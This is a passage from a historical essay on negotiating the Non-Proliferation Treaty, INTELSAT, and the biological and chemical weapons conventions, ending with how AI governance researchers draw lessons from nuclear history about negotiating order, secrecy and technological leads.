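That July, Washington told its delegate in Geneva to sound out the Soviet representative, Alexei Roshchin, on a simple ban on transfers, presenting it as a personal idea that committed neither government. Roshchin replied that it did not cover groups of states. On 30 August William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told Rusk that no treaty was possible without such a ban. Foster thought the ban could still allow the United States to consult allies about nuclear planning and keep American weapons in their countries, provided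 it held a veto over the weapons' use. In early September Walt Rostow, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, recommended agreeing with the Russians first and then persuading the Europeans.

Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met on 22 and 24 September and agreed on the outline. Their negotiators then met in Foster's rooms at the Waldorf-Astoria in New York until shortly before Christmas. They worked ad referendum, meaning neither government was bound until it approved the text.

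They soon drafted a clause barring the transfer of weapons to any state "individually or collectively" with other members of an alliance. Johnson discussed it with his advisers at Camp David on 1 and 2 October and rejected it. He was willing to give up the NATO force in practice, but he did not want to sign a text that seemed to ignore the alliance. The allies were absent, but they had already narrowed what the United States would accept, as the ally does in the earlier numerical example.

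The negotiators solved the problem with a more general phrase. Article I forbids a nuclear-weapon state to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". A fleet owned by several allies is a recipient, so the clause ruled out the force without mentioning it. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, said it did so without poking the Germans in the nose. Article II forbids non-nuclear states to receive such weapons or make their own. The two governments had agreed on both articles by December 1966, and the wording remained in the final treaty.

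West Germany was uneasy about the talks. On 26 October its ambassador had asked the State Department to explain "conflicting information" about them, and the department replied that there would be no agreement without prior consultation. The Germans were being consulted, but about a bargain whose outline already existed. Their position softened after Willy Brandt became foreign minister that December, since he wanted better relations with Moscow and thought the NATO force unrealistic. A new NATO committee on nuclear planning also gave the allies a say in policy without giving them weapons.

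The Americans assured their allies that the treaty would not prevent joint planning or the stationing of American weapons in Europe, and that a future federal European state could inherit the British or French arsenal. They gave these interpretations to the Soviet delegation on 28 April 1967. Roshchin answered that one government's interpretation could not bind the Soviet Union, but Moscow did not insist that the Americans withdraw theirs. Moscow thought such a federation unlikely, and it too valued the freedom to station weapons on its allies' territory.

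The Soviet Union had an easier time with its own allies. Timerbaev recalls some friction with Romania, whose diplomats passed on what happened at bloc meetings, so the Soviets told them less.

### The blank article

Agreement on inspections took another year, and here the resistance came from Western Europe. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany already had a common nuclear agency, Euratom, with its own inspectors. They did not want outsiders in their plants, partly because they feared industrial espionage. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspections, arguing that otherwise American allies would be inspecting themselves. Rusk saw a wider risk that, if Euratom inspected its own members, other regions might form their own small "families" of states and refuse outside inspectors too.

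In March 1967 the Americans suggested that Euratom continue its inspections for up to three years while it worked out an arrangement with the IAEA. If they failed to agree, the IAEA would take over. The West German government rejected this, although Brandt thought it acceptable. West Germany and Italy did not even want the committee to discuss the two articles the rivals had already settled.

Junior negotiators worked out the solution in informal talks, including one on a mountain railway above Lake Geneva. Bunn remembered Timerbaev proposing that non-nuclear states could make safeguards agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other states". The Soviet delegation had found a precedent in the Latin American nuclear-free zone treaty, which had opened for signature that February. The proposed wording allowed the Euratom countries to negotiate as a group, keep their own inspectors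 and let the IAEA check the results. It also allowed Moscow to say that the IAEA was still responsible everywhere.

The idea was not ready when the co-chairmen submitted separate but identical drafts on 24 August 1967, and both drafts left the safeguards article blank. The drafts were separate because Moscow did not want to call an unfinished treaty a joint one.

The negotiators agreed on a text in September and tried to make it easier for their governments to accept. The Americans sent it home as the "Roshchin plan" and the Soviets sent it to Moscow as the "Foster plan", so that each government would think the offer came from the other. This nearly went wrong when the American ambassador in Moscow called it the Roshchin plan and Gromyko called it the Foster plan. A history released by the State Department (2018) lists German, Italian and Japanese objections to the text, five principles that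 the Euratom states set out on 24 October, and a revised American proposal of 2 November.

The allies won a revised version that applied safeguards to nuclear material and dropped a separate reference to reactors. The Soviet delegation objected but accepted the change because inspectors following the material would enter the reactors anyway. In December Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, pressing him to agree. Johnson also offered to put American civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, which partly answered the complaint that inspection would burden only the industries of non-nuclear states. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted a complete draft on 18 January 1968.

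This was slow, but it gave the allies something of value. Euratom signed its agreement with the IAEA in 1973, and West Germany and Italy ratified the NPT in 1975. If the United States and the Soviet Union had forced through the first Soviet draft, which mentioned only the IAEA, those two countries might have stayed out, and the treaty would have failed to bind West Germany, the country that worried the Soviet Union most.

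### What the non-nuclear states changed

The August 1967 draft would have required non-nuclear states to give up nuclear weapons permanently but required very little of the nuclear states, and it mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. In September the Mexican delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed several amendments. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, Burr (2018) traces the disarmament article to non-nuclear states' fear of being "frozen indefinitely into second class status".

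Castañeda wanted the nuclear powers to promise to negotiate in good faith on specific steps, including an end to all tests and the elimination of their stockpiles. The superpowers accepted the duty to negotiate but not the specific steps. The final Article VI requires all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Sweden had suggested the reference to an early date.

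The non-nuclear states therefore had to act first. They gave up nuclear weapons on joining and had to accept inspections by a deadline, while the nuclear states had no deadline for reducing their arsenals. The two largest nuclear powers had drafted the text that set this order, and later amendments softened it but did not reverse it.

| Subject | Draft of August 1967 | Final treaty | States that shaped the result |
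|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring and acquiring weapons | Full ban | No change | The two rivals, within limits that NATO allies set |
| Safeguards | Blank | IAEA agreements, made singly or as a group | The two rivals and the Euratom states |
| Peaceful use | A right to nuclear energy | Also a duty on states able to help others | Mexico and other non-nuclear states |
| Peaceful explosions | Ban on having the devices | Also a promise to share any benefits | Mexico, with pressure from Brazil and India |
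| Disarmament | Preamble only | Duty to negotiate in good faith | Mexico, Sweden and other non-nuclear states |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Italy and West Germany, among others |
| Review | One conference after five years | More every five years if a majority asks | Sweden, among others |

The Americans had missed an opportunity with the clause on duration. In August 1966 one of their negotiators suggested a term of five or ten years, with a conference in the last six months to decide whether the treaty should continue. He thought this would make the treaty easier for West Germany to accept. The Americans did not pursue the idea until the allies objected to a permanent treaty.

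India and Brazil wanted more freedom to develop nuclear explosives than the two superpowers would allow. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, thought India had to keep open the option of building a bomb because China and Pakistan were its neighbours. Brazil objected to the loss of sovereignty and wanted to build explosives for civil engineering. Nobody could show how such a device differed from a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty banned non-nuclear states from having either.

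In August 1967 Roshchin told Foster that the committee could not endorse a treaty without unanimity, but that the co-chairmen could find a procedure for reporting their draft to the General Assembly, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. The Assembly took up the text in April 1968, and at the end of May the two governments made final changes, strengthening the passages on peaceful use and adding to the preamble. On 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and Argentina, Brazil, France and India were among those that abstained. The People's Republic of China had no seat at the United Nations.

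The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. Only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, and any of them that joins can block an amendment. France and China joined in 1992, but India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

### The London suppliers

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The test did not break the NPT, because India had never signed the treaty. The United States then tried to get the main exporters of nuclear technology to apply the same conditions to their sales, so that none could win orders by setting looser ones.

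US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger authorised secret approaches to a few nuclear suppliers. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* names the seven founders as Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany. They met in London from 1975 and became known as the London Club, and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France was harder to bring in than the Soviet Union because it had not joined the NPT and wanted to sell nuclear plants.

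This division lasted into the negotiations. In 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed that suppliers deal only with countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. According to NonPro Archive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), most delegations supported this, but the French did not. In 1978 fifteen governments published guidelines through the IAEA that required safeguards on their exports and called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can be used to make bomb material. The group did not generally require customers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards until 1992.

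The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, so they fall short of international control. Each government applies them through its own export licences. The group did not meet regularly between 1978 and 1991. It had 29 members by June 1993, according to NonPro Archive's *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023), and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* now lists 48.

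Developing countries complained that a secret cartel was rewriting the NPT. They had given up the bomb and accepted inspectors, and Article IV promised them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful use. Then a group they did not belong to decided which technology they should not have. France, which had refused to sign the treaty, helped write those rules. The suppliers could reasonably answer that a country could build an enrichment plant legally, leave the treaty and then make bombs. But they also kept the group small knowing that a meeting that included their customers would probably have agreed on weaker conditions.

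### How much the order explains

The test ban gives the best evidence on whether it helps to settle terms with a rival first, because the terms changed while the negotiating partners stayed almost the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent nearly five years trying to agree on a complete ban and failed. Once they left underground tests out of the ban, they agreed on a partial one in eleven days. Negotiating with the rival made it possible to find acceptable terms, but it could not make Khrushchev accept inspectors.

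The NPT required even less of the United States and the Soviet Union, because most of its obligations fell on other states. A Soviet foreign ministry paper of 1966 listed ten countries that might soon make nuclear weapons and called West Germany especially dangerous. The list also included Italy, Japan and Israel, and the United States did not want them to have nuclear weapons either. Rivals can easily agree to restrain third parties when neither has to open its own arsenal to inspection, so the NPT is weak evidence that they would agree to restrain each other.

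Still, the order arguably mattered. The American draft of 1965 left room for a NATO nuclear force that the United States had planned with its allies, and Moscow would not discuss it. The two sides agreed within months once the Americans tested terms with Moscow before presenting them to NATO. But the plan for the force was already close to collapse, so Johnson gave up much less by dropping it than Kennedy would have. The Americans also went back to their allies repeatedly before committing themselves. This was close to what Stimson had recommended in 1945.

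The charge that the treaty was unequal lasted because it concerned the treaty's terms. A conference of all states might have written a more equal treaty, with dates for disarmament, but the two superpowers had shown in their response to Mexico that they would not sign one. Other countries had at least secured a second chance to bargain by insisting on a limited term. When the 25-year term ended in 1995, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, but only after the nuclear powers had reaffirmed their commitment to eliminating their arsenals.

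## Satellites, biological weapons and chemical weapons, 1964 to 1993

While it was still arguing with the Soviet Union over a NATO nuclear force, the United States was organising satellite communications with its allies. It could build satellites without the Soviet Union, but a commercial system needed foreign customers and ground stations. The result was INTELSAT, an international consortium that owned and ran communications satellites. Some researchers now propose it as a model for a joint AI project. Because INTELSAT was set up to share a technology, the Soviet Union could stay out without endangering its members. The two later treaties on biological and chemical weapons were bans, and a rival that stayed out of them could endanger the countries that joined.

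### Allies before Moscow

In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build a global system. Early in 1964 the United States was still the only country that had launched communications satellites. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a meeting with European and Canadian officials in Rome that February, set out US aims, which included starting quickly, reflecting American leadership and having one global system instead of several competing ones. The paper noted that American bargaining power might peak in the early years, and predicted that the Europeans would ask for assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the first stage.

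Comsat preferred to bargain with governments separately. The European Conference on Satellite Communications, which represented twenty-two governments, refused to do so and said its members were "determined to negotiate in common". The United States gave way and offered to send a delegation in April. The Europeans also disliked a plan to reserve about half the system for the American military. Sweden and Austria said this would keep them out. The Defense Department eventually built its own satellites.

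The United States first suggested talks to Moscow in February 1963, but the Soviet government accepted only a year later. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, then recommended waiting until June. By that time, he wrote, talks with the Europeans should have advanced far enough that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". The slow Soviet reply had given Chayes the chance to put talks with the Europeans first and so stop a rival from reshaping the terms.

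The American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva on 15 June 1964. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, the Soviets asked why control should depend on telephone traffic, with so little weight given to television. They also objected that countries joining after six months would have to accept whatever financial terms the founders set. The Americans answered that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

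### Votes in proportion to investment

Nineteen countries attended the conference that completed the interim agreement in July 1964, according to the law journal note *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965). Almost all were Western states or their partners. The agreement opened for signature on 20 August. Its text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a quota that set its share of costs and ownership and its votes on the governing committee. The last column of the table below shows what would happen if later members took all the votes the agreement allowed them.

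| Member | Votes in 1964 (per cent) | Share of the estimated $200 million cost | Votes if newcomers reached their limit (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0 | $122.0 million | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | $16.8 million | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | $12.2 million | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | $12.2 million | 5.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 | $7.5 million | 3.1 |
| Fourteen others | 14.65 | $29.3 million | 12.2 |
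| Newcomers | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |

Comsat could decide ordinary questions alone. Important ones, such as the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. Comsat was the largest, with 61 votes, so a decision needed 73.5. Comsat could reach that total with Britain and France (75.5 votes) but fell just short with Britain and Canada (73.15). The other eighteen members had 39 votes in total, so they could block some of Comsat's plans but could never outvote it.

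Newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion as countries joined. Comsat's 61 per cent share could therefore fall only to 50.6 per cent (83 per cent of 61), so it would have kept a majority however many countries joined.

### The renegotiation of 1969 to 1971

The founders had agreed to replace these terms. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference. Wider membership changed whom the Americans had to satisfy in the renegotiation, but did not cause it. COMSAT's *About 400 Delegates, Observers Attend INTELSAT Conference* (1969) puts the membership at 68 countries when the conference opened in Washington on 24 February.

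In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, recalled that the INTELSAT negotiations took twenty-seven months, although President Johnson's chief negotiator had hoped to finish in one meeting. Most members wanted an international organisation instead of one run by Comsat. They agreed that Comsat would continue to manage the satellites under contract for six years before an international staff took over. European governments also wanted the right to build regional systems. The United States opposed these at first but eventually accepted them, subject to a review that would assess whether they would harm INTELSAT but could only make a recommendation.

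The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) tied each member's investment to its use of the system. It capped each governor's share of the board's votes at 40 per cent and divided any excess equally among the other governors. Important decisions needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their weight. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could now overrule the United States even if it held 40 per cent of the votes, so it needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision.

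Because they started as a small group, the founders could launch their first satellite in April 1965, long before a conference of all states could have agreed on a constitution. The early launch supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's case for beginning with the most willing. But latecomers did not simply have to accept the founders' terms, because the first agreement had an expiry date and the system became more valuable as countries joined. Washburn thought Comsat's managers understood that an organisation growing so fast had to change.

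The agreement took effect on 12 February 1973 without the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) lists three Soviet objections to INTELSAT. Moscow would have had so little traffic that joining in 1964 would have given it only 0.5 per cent of the votes. It also considered the goal of a single global system hostile to its own satellites, and complained that the membership rules shut out East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and the People's Republic of China. Giving Moscow a vote closer to its political importance would have met the first objection. But the Americans wanted a single system under their leadership, so an earlier invitation would probably have failed too.

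The Soviet Union set up Intersputnik as a competitor to INTELSAT in November 1971. Each member had one vote, though only Moscow could launch the satellites. In May 1972 Intersputnik had nine members, all communist, while INTELSAT had 83. By then Moscow had agreed to use INTELSAT satellites for the emergency "hot line" to Washington, and by 1985 it was using the system more widely without being a member. The Soviet Union's absence had deprived INTELSAT of some customers but done it little other harm.

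### Britain separates germs from gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had left states free to keep chemical and biological weapons. By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). In August 1968, Britain proposed that the disarmament committee in Geneva deal with biological weapons before chemical weapons. Armies had used gas on a large scale and might want to use it again, but they had little experience with disease as a weapon and could not easily control it.

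In July 1969 Britain submitted a draft convention banning biological weapons. Under the draft, a state that believed it had been the victim of a biological attack could ask the UN secretary-general to investigate. The draft did not provide for regular inspections, which British officials thought could not reliably verify a ban. The Soviet bloc and many non-aligned states objected to separating biological from chemical weapons, partly because they feared that a treaty on biological weapons alone would leave governments with less reason to give up chemical ones.

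On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, but kept its research on defence. The International Committee of the Red Cross's overview, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, credits this decision with helping to win other governments over to the British approach. Nixon gave up something he could have traded in negotiations, but the United States still had chemical and nuclear weapons and had decided that it could do without biological ones.

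On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies presented a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. The Press' *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971) called this a sudden change after two years of criticising the British text. The United States and the Soviet Union then worked out a common text and submitted it as separate drafts on 5 August, as they had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) notes that the two drafts were identical except for their titles.

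The common draft left out the secretary-general's investigations, so a government with a complaint would have to take it to the Security Council and risk a Soviet veto. Britain, which had started the negotiation, refused to sponsor the draft, according to a press report of 6 August listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. Within days Britain joined Canada in proposing changes. This did not restore the investigation procedure, because the United States had already accepted the Soviet position and was not relying on the treaty to justify its own disarmament.

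The committee finished its work on 28 September 1971, less than two months after receiving the identical drafts, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA. In December the General Assembly commended the convention by 110 votes to none with one abstention, as the legal scholar Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov records. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

### The Soviet violation

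The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, making or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. Parties had nine months to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use. They did not have to declare what they held or admit inspectors.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and receive ratifications. Around the time the convention opened for signature, the Soviet Union was planning to expand its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian work and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States questioned Moscow about the outbreak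 but did not formally complain to the Security Council.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and ordered an end to the offensive work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says the programme "supposedly" closed that year. Russia never allowed foreign inspectors into its main military biological laboratories.

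### Twenty years of talks on chemical weapons

The BWC required its parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed to this clause in *Ban on Biological Weapons* (1971), the day after the superpowers presented their drafts. In the spring of 1972 the Soviet bloc proposed a chemical ban modelled on the biological one, without international inspection. Britain and the United States opposed it. Both superpowers had large chemical stockpiles, and the United States was unwilling to destroy its own on trust.

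The Geneva committee, which still needed consensus, made little progress in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union also held bilateral talks between 1976 and 1980. They agreed on much of what a treaty should ban but not on compulsory inspections. This is useful evidence about which states should negotiate first, because the main disagreement remained even without the other states.

In April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty banning chemical weapons in Geneva. It provided for challenge inspections, in which any party could demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site and the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union rejected this as licensed spying. The deadlock ended on 6 August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Geneva conference that his government would accept compulsory challenge inspections. That October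 Soviet officers showed foreign diplomats their chemical munitions at Shikhany, a military site on the Volga.

Western governments now had to consider what inspectors might see on their own territory. In July 1991 the United States, Australia, Britain and Japan proposed giving the inspected country more time and more control over access. The final treaty provides for "managed access". The inspected country may cover equipment or shut down computers unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The United States had similarly backed away from its own demands during the missile talks of the 1980s.

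### The two largest stockpiles

Once the Soviet Union had accepted inspection, its talks with the United States became more productive. In September 1989 Shevardnadze and the American secretary of state, James Baker, met in Wyoming and signed a memorandum on exchanging data. Each government would tell the other the size and locations of its chemical weapons stockpile, then allow visits and trial inspections. The Soviet Union reported about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 30,000.

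On 1 June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons, destroy at least half of each country's stockpile by the end of 1999, and reduce each stockpile to 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2002. The agreement never took effect, partly because Russia could not afford to build destruction plants on time. Other governments could still see that the two states with the largest stockpiles had agreed on roughly how to destroy them.

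Governments still disagreed about the order of obligations. In 1989 Bush offered to destroy 98 per cent of American chemical weapons within eight years of a treaty taking effect, but to keep the last 2 per cent until every state capable of making such weapons had joined. Many governments thought this would create another treaty with two classes of member. In May 1991, after the Gulf War, Bush dropped the condition and promised to destroy the whole stockpile.

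The treaty set one timetable for all states that possessed chemical weapons. Each had to destroy 1 per cent of its main category of weapons within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20 per cent within five years, 45 per cent within seven and the rest within ten. A state with 40,000 tonnes had to destroy only 400 in the first three years. The slow start gave governments time to build plants that could destroy the weapons safely, and it let each rival see the other begin before giving up most of its own weapons.

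### Suppliers and chemical companies

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, after buying many of the ingredients from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought together fifteen Western governments, which became known as the Australia Group, to coordinate their export controls. Developing countries complained that these controls held back legitimate industry, as they had about the nuclear suppliers' rules. In August 1992 the group's members promised to review their controls for countries that complied fully with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The promise helped make the convention's text acceptable, though the group continued to meet.

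Verifying a chemical weapons ban also meant inspecting ordinary factories. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Chemical companies did not want a reputation for arming Iraq, but they also worried about losing trade secrets. Their experts helped negotiators sort chemicals into lists by how dangerous they were and how widely industry used them, with the strictest rules for those with few civilian uses. Companies opened plants for trial inspections, and in September 1989 industry representatives met officials from more than sixty countries in Canberra. Inspectors could not have learned nearly as much about these plants without the companies' help.

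Australia proposed a complete compromise text in March 1992, and the conference's German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, settled most of the remaining issues over the following months. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed it within three days. It took effect in April 1997.

### Order or verification

Both conventions were negotiated in the same Geneva forum, and agreement between Washington and Moscow made each possible. They differed much more in how parties could check one another's compliance.

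| Subject | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring weapons | No requirement | Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for a state |
| Routine inspection | None | Military sites and chemical plants |
| A suspected violation | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Inspection on demand, unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it |
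| Time to destroy weapons | Nine months | Ten years, with up to five more in special cases |

The two treaties also had different results. The Soviet Union enlarged its biological programme after joining the BWC, while under the CWC inspectors watched Russia destroy its declared stockpile by 2017 and the United States by 2023, though both missed their deadlines by years. Political changes in Moscow explain part of this difference, since Gorbachev and Yeltsin wanted better relations with the West. But the secret biological programme continued under Gorbachev while his government was opening its chemical sites to visitors. The same leadership behaved differently depending on whether it expected inspection, which makes verification a better explanation than the political climate alone.

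Inspection has not prevented every violation. During the chemical talks, Soviet scientists secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, and Britain accused Russia of using one in Salisbury in 2018. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces kept using chemical weapons. No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors have had more success with large stockpiles and factories than with small amounts that a government conceals.

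Biological weapons are mostly a problem of the second kind. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from a small culture fairly quickly, and NTI points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make them. Copying the CWC's rules would therefore not have guaranteed the same result, but inspectors free to visit Biopreparat's plants repeatedly could hardly have missed the inconsistencies at such a large enterprise.

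The United States could not have secured a verified biological ban in 1971 by choosing different negotiating partners. Moscow refused compulsory inspection of chemical weapons for another sixteen years, both in the full conference and in private talks. The realistic alternative was probably no treaty. Britain's decision to deal with biological weapons before chemical ones led to a quick agreement because it postponed the question of inspection. Leaving underground tests out of the 1963 test ban had worked in much the same way, but compliance with that treaty could be checked from a distance, which was not possible for the biological ban.

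From 1995 to 2001 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections to the treaty, in a negotiation open to all of them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably not catch cheats but could expose its defensive research and its companies' secrets.

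## What AI researchers have taken from the atomic case

AI governance researchers have drawn on most of these agreements, but they compare AI with nuclear technology especially often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. The earlier works often study the 1940s, while the later ones more often study the IAEA, the NPT and other arms treaties. Hatz searched only for works in English, so the review reveals little about how Chinese researchers interpret the same history.

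Zaidi and Dafoe deal most directly with the atomic talks. They draw nine lessons from 1943 to 1951, basing them mainly on how officials made decisions rather than on the outcome, which is only one observation. Five bear on negotiation: radical proposals can become policy, their supporters may be cynical, secrecy distorts decisions, governments improvise, and attempts to cooperate carry risks.

### Radical plans and half-hearted supporters

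In 1946 Washington seriously considered handing the world's uranium mines to an international body, a plan that would normally have sounded absurd. Zaidi and Dafoe think it did so because the bomb was so disruptive and because a terrible war had just discredited ordinary politics. Atomic scientists with great public standing also campaigned for the plan. Governments considering AI have not been through a comparable war or an event like Hiroshima. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) says that analysts could describe a nuclear war in realistic detail. Scenarios of AI catastrophe are vaguer, so he doubts that they can support a strong consensus yet.

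The lesson about radical proposals also covers only one side of a negotiation. The 1946 plan won support in Washington, where its authors worked, and Zaidi and Dafoe have much less evidence about Moscow. A shock may lead a government to propose bolder measures without making its rival more willing to accept them.

Much of the support for international control was weak, even in Washington. Some officials who thought mainly about national power backed it because the public liked it, and because they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one, since they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. More committed supporters gave up later. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer, who had drafted much of the original plan, was asking Frederick Osborn,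 Baruch's successor on the UNAEC, to pull out of the talks.

Cynical support of this kind affects the choice of forum. A government that mainly wants credit for trying, or somebody to blame, gets more from a debate in front of many states than from a private offer that its rival might accept.

Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for officials close to retirement, who can pursue idealistic policies at little personal risk. Stimson is one of their examples, but his retirement left him unable to defend his plan.

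The finding that governments muddle through suggests that it is hard to plan the order in which to approach negotiating partners. In the autumn of 1945 the United States changed its order within six weeks, and public opinion gave officials little guidance. In polls that October, 17 per cent of Americans supported control through the Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the great powers and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. The poll questions covered different proposals, so the gap does not prove that the public preferred a great-power deal.

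### Secrecy and the length of a lead

A state that expects a long lead has less reason to bargain early, and in 1945 hardly anybody in Washington could check how long the American lead would last. Groves based his estimate of twenty years partly on a belief that the United States and its allies could corner the world's uranium. He treated the effort to buy it as a state secret, so he did not have to defend the assumption. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, secrecy rules also stifled Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought the Soviet Union could find good ore and build a bomb fairly quickly. Military planners were no better informed. A January 1946 plan to attack 17 Soviet cities called for 196 bombs, half of them in reserve, when the United States had fewer than ten.

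Zaidi and Dafoe concede that secrecy can sometimes help because it lets a leader make an offer that a hostile public would punish, and they cite Richard Nixon's approach to China. An early approach to a rival may need such secrecy. But the damage in 1945 came from secrecy inside one government, which kept the people deciding whether to negotiate from testing the most important assumption.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) gives reasons to doubt that such leads last. He compared the wartime programmes of the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan, grading each step of the work by how long it took and how many programmes failed at it. Some steps needed enormous amounts of money and labour. At its peak the American project employed about one in every thousand people in the country. Other steps needed only an idea or a correct measurement.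 British and German scientists both measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out as a reactor material. The Americans told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never discovered theirs.

Soviet scientists wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator (the material that slows neutrons down). In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and the Soviet team found a workable layout almost immediately. A single leak can therefore eliminate a lead that depends on an idea.

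Attempts at secrecy sometimes revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. In August 1945 the American government released an official account of the project, then cut a sentence about a reactor problem from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions and learned that the problem was important.

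Ord thinks that one of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could be built. Governments hesitated to spend heavily on a project that might never work, until Hiroshima showed that it could. The Soviet Union expanded its programme at once. This supports Bohr's argument for approaching a rival before a new weapon has been demonstrated. AI companies demonstrate what is possible with every product they release, so the argument now applies only to capabilities that nobody has yet shown in public.

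Hatz reports Ord's conclusion that even security as tight as that at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory would leave rival AI teams close behind. If so, a leading state that spends a year agreeing terms with its allies may lose some of the lead it meant to bargain with. But the five atomic programmes Ord draws on are not independent tests, because Britain folded its work into the American project, the Soviet Union spied on both, and all five worked under the pressure of a world war.

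### Comparisons with other agreements

Vermeer compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear technology was dangerous, very expensive to develop, and dependent on materials that governments could monitor. Encryption also worried security officials, but anybody could write and copy the software, and American export controls failed to stop it spreading. In the 1970s, genetic engineering researchers worldwide paused some DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, and Soviet scientists joined the consensus. That consensus has since weakened. In 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have produced the first babies with edited genes, violating his country's regulations.

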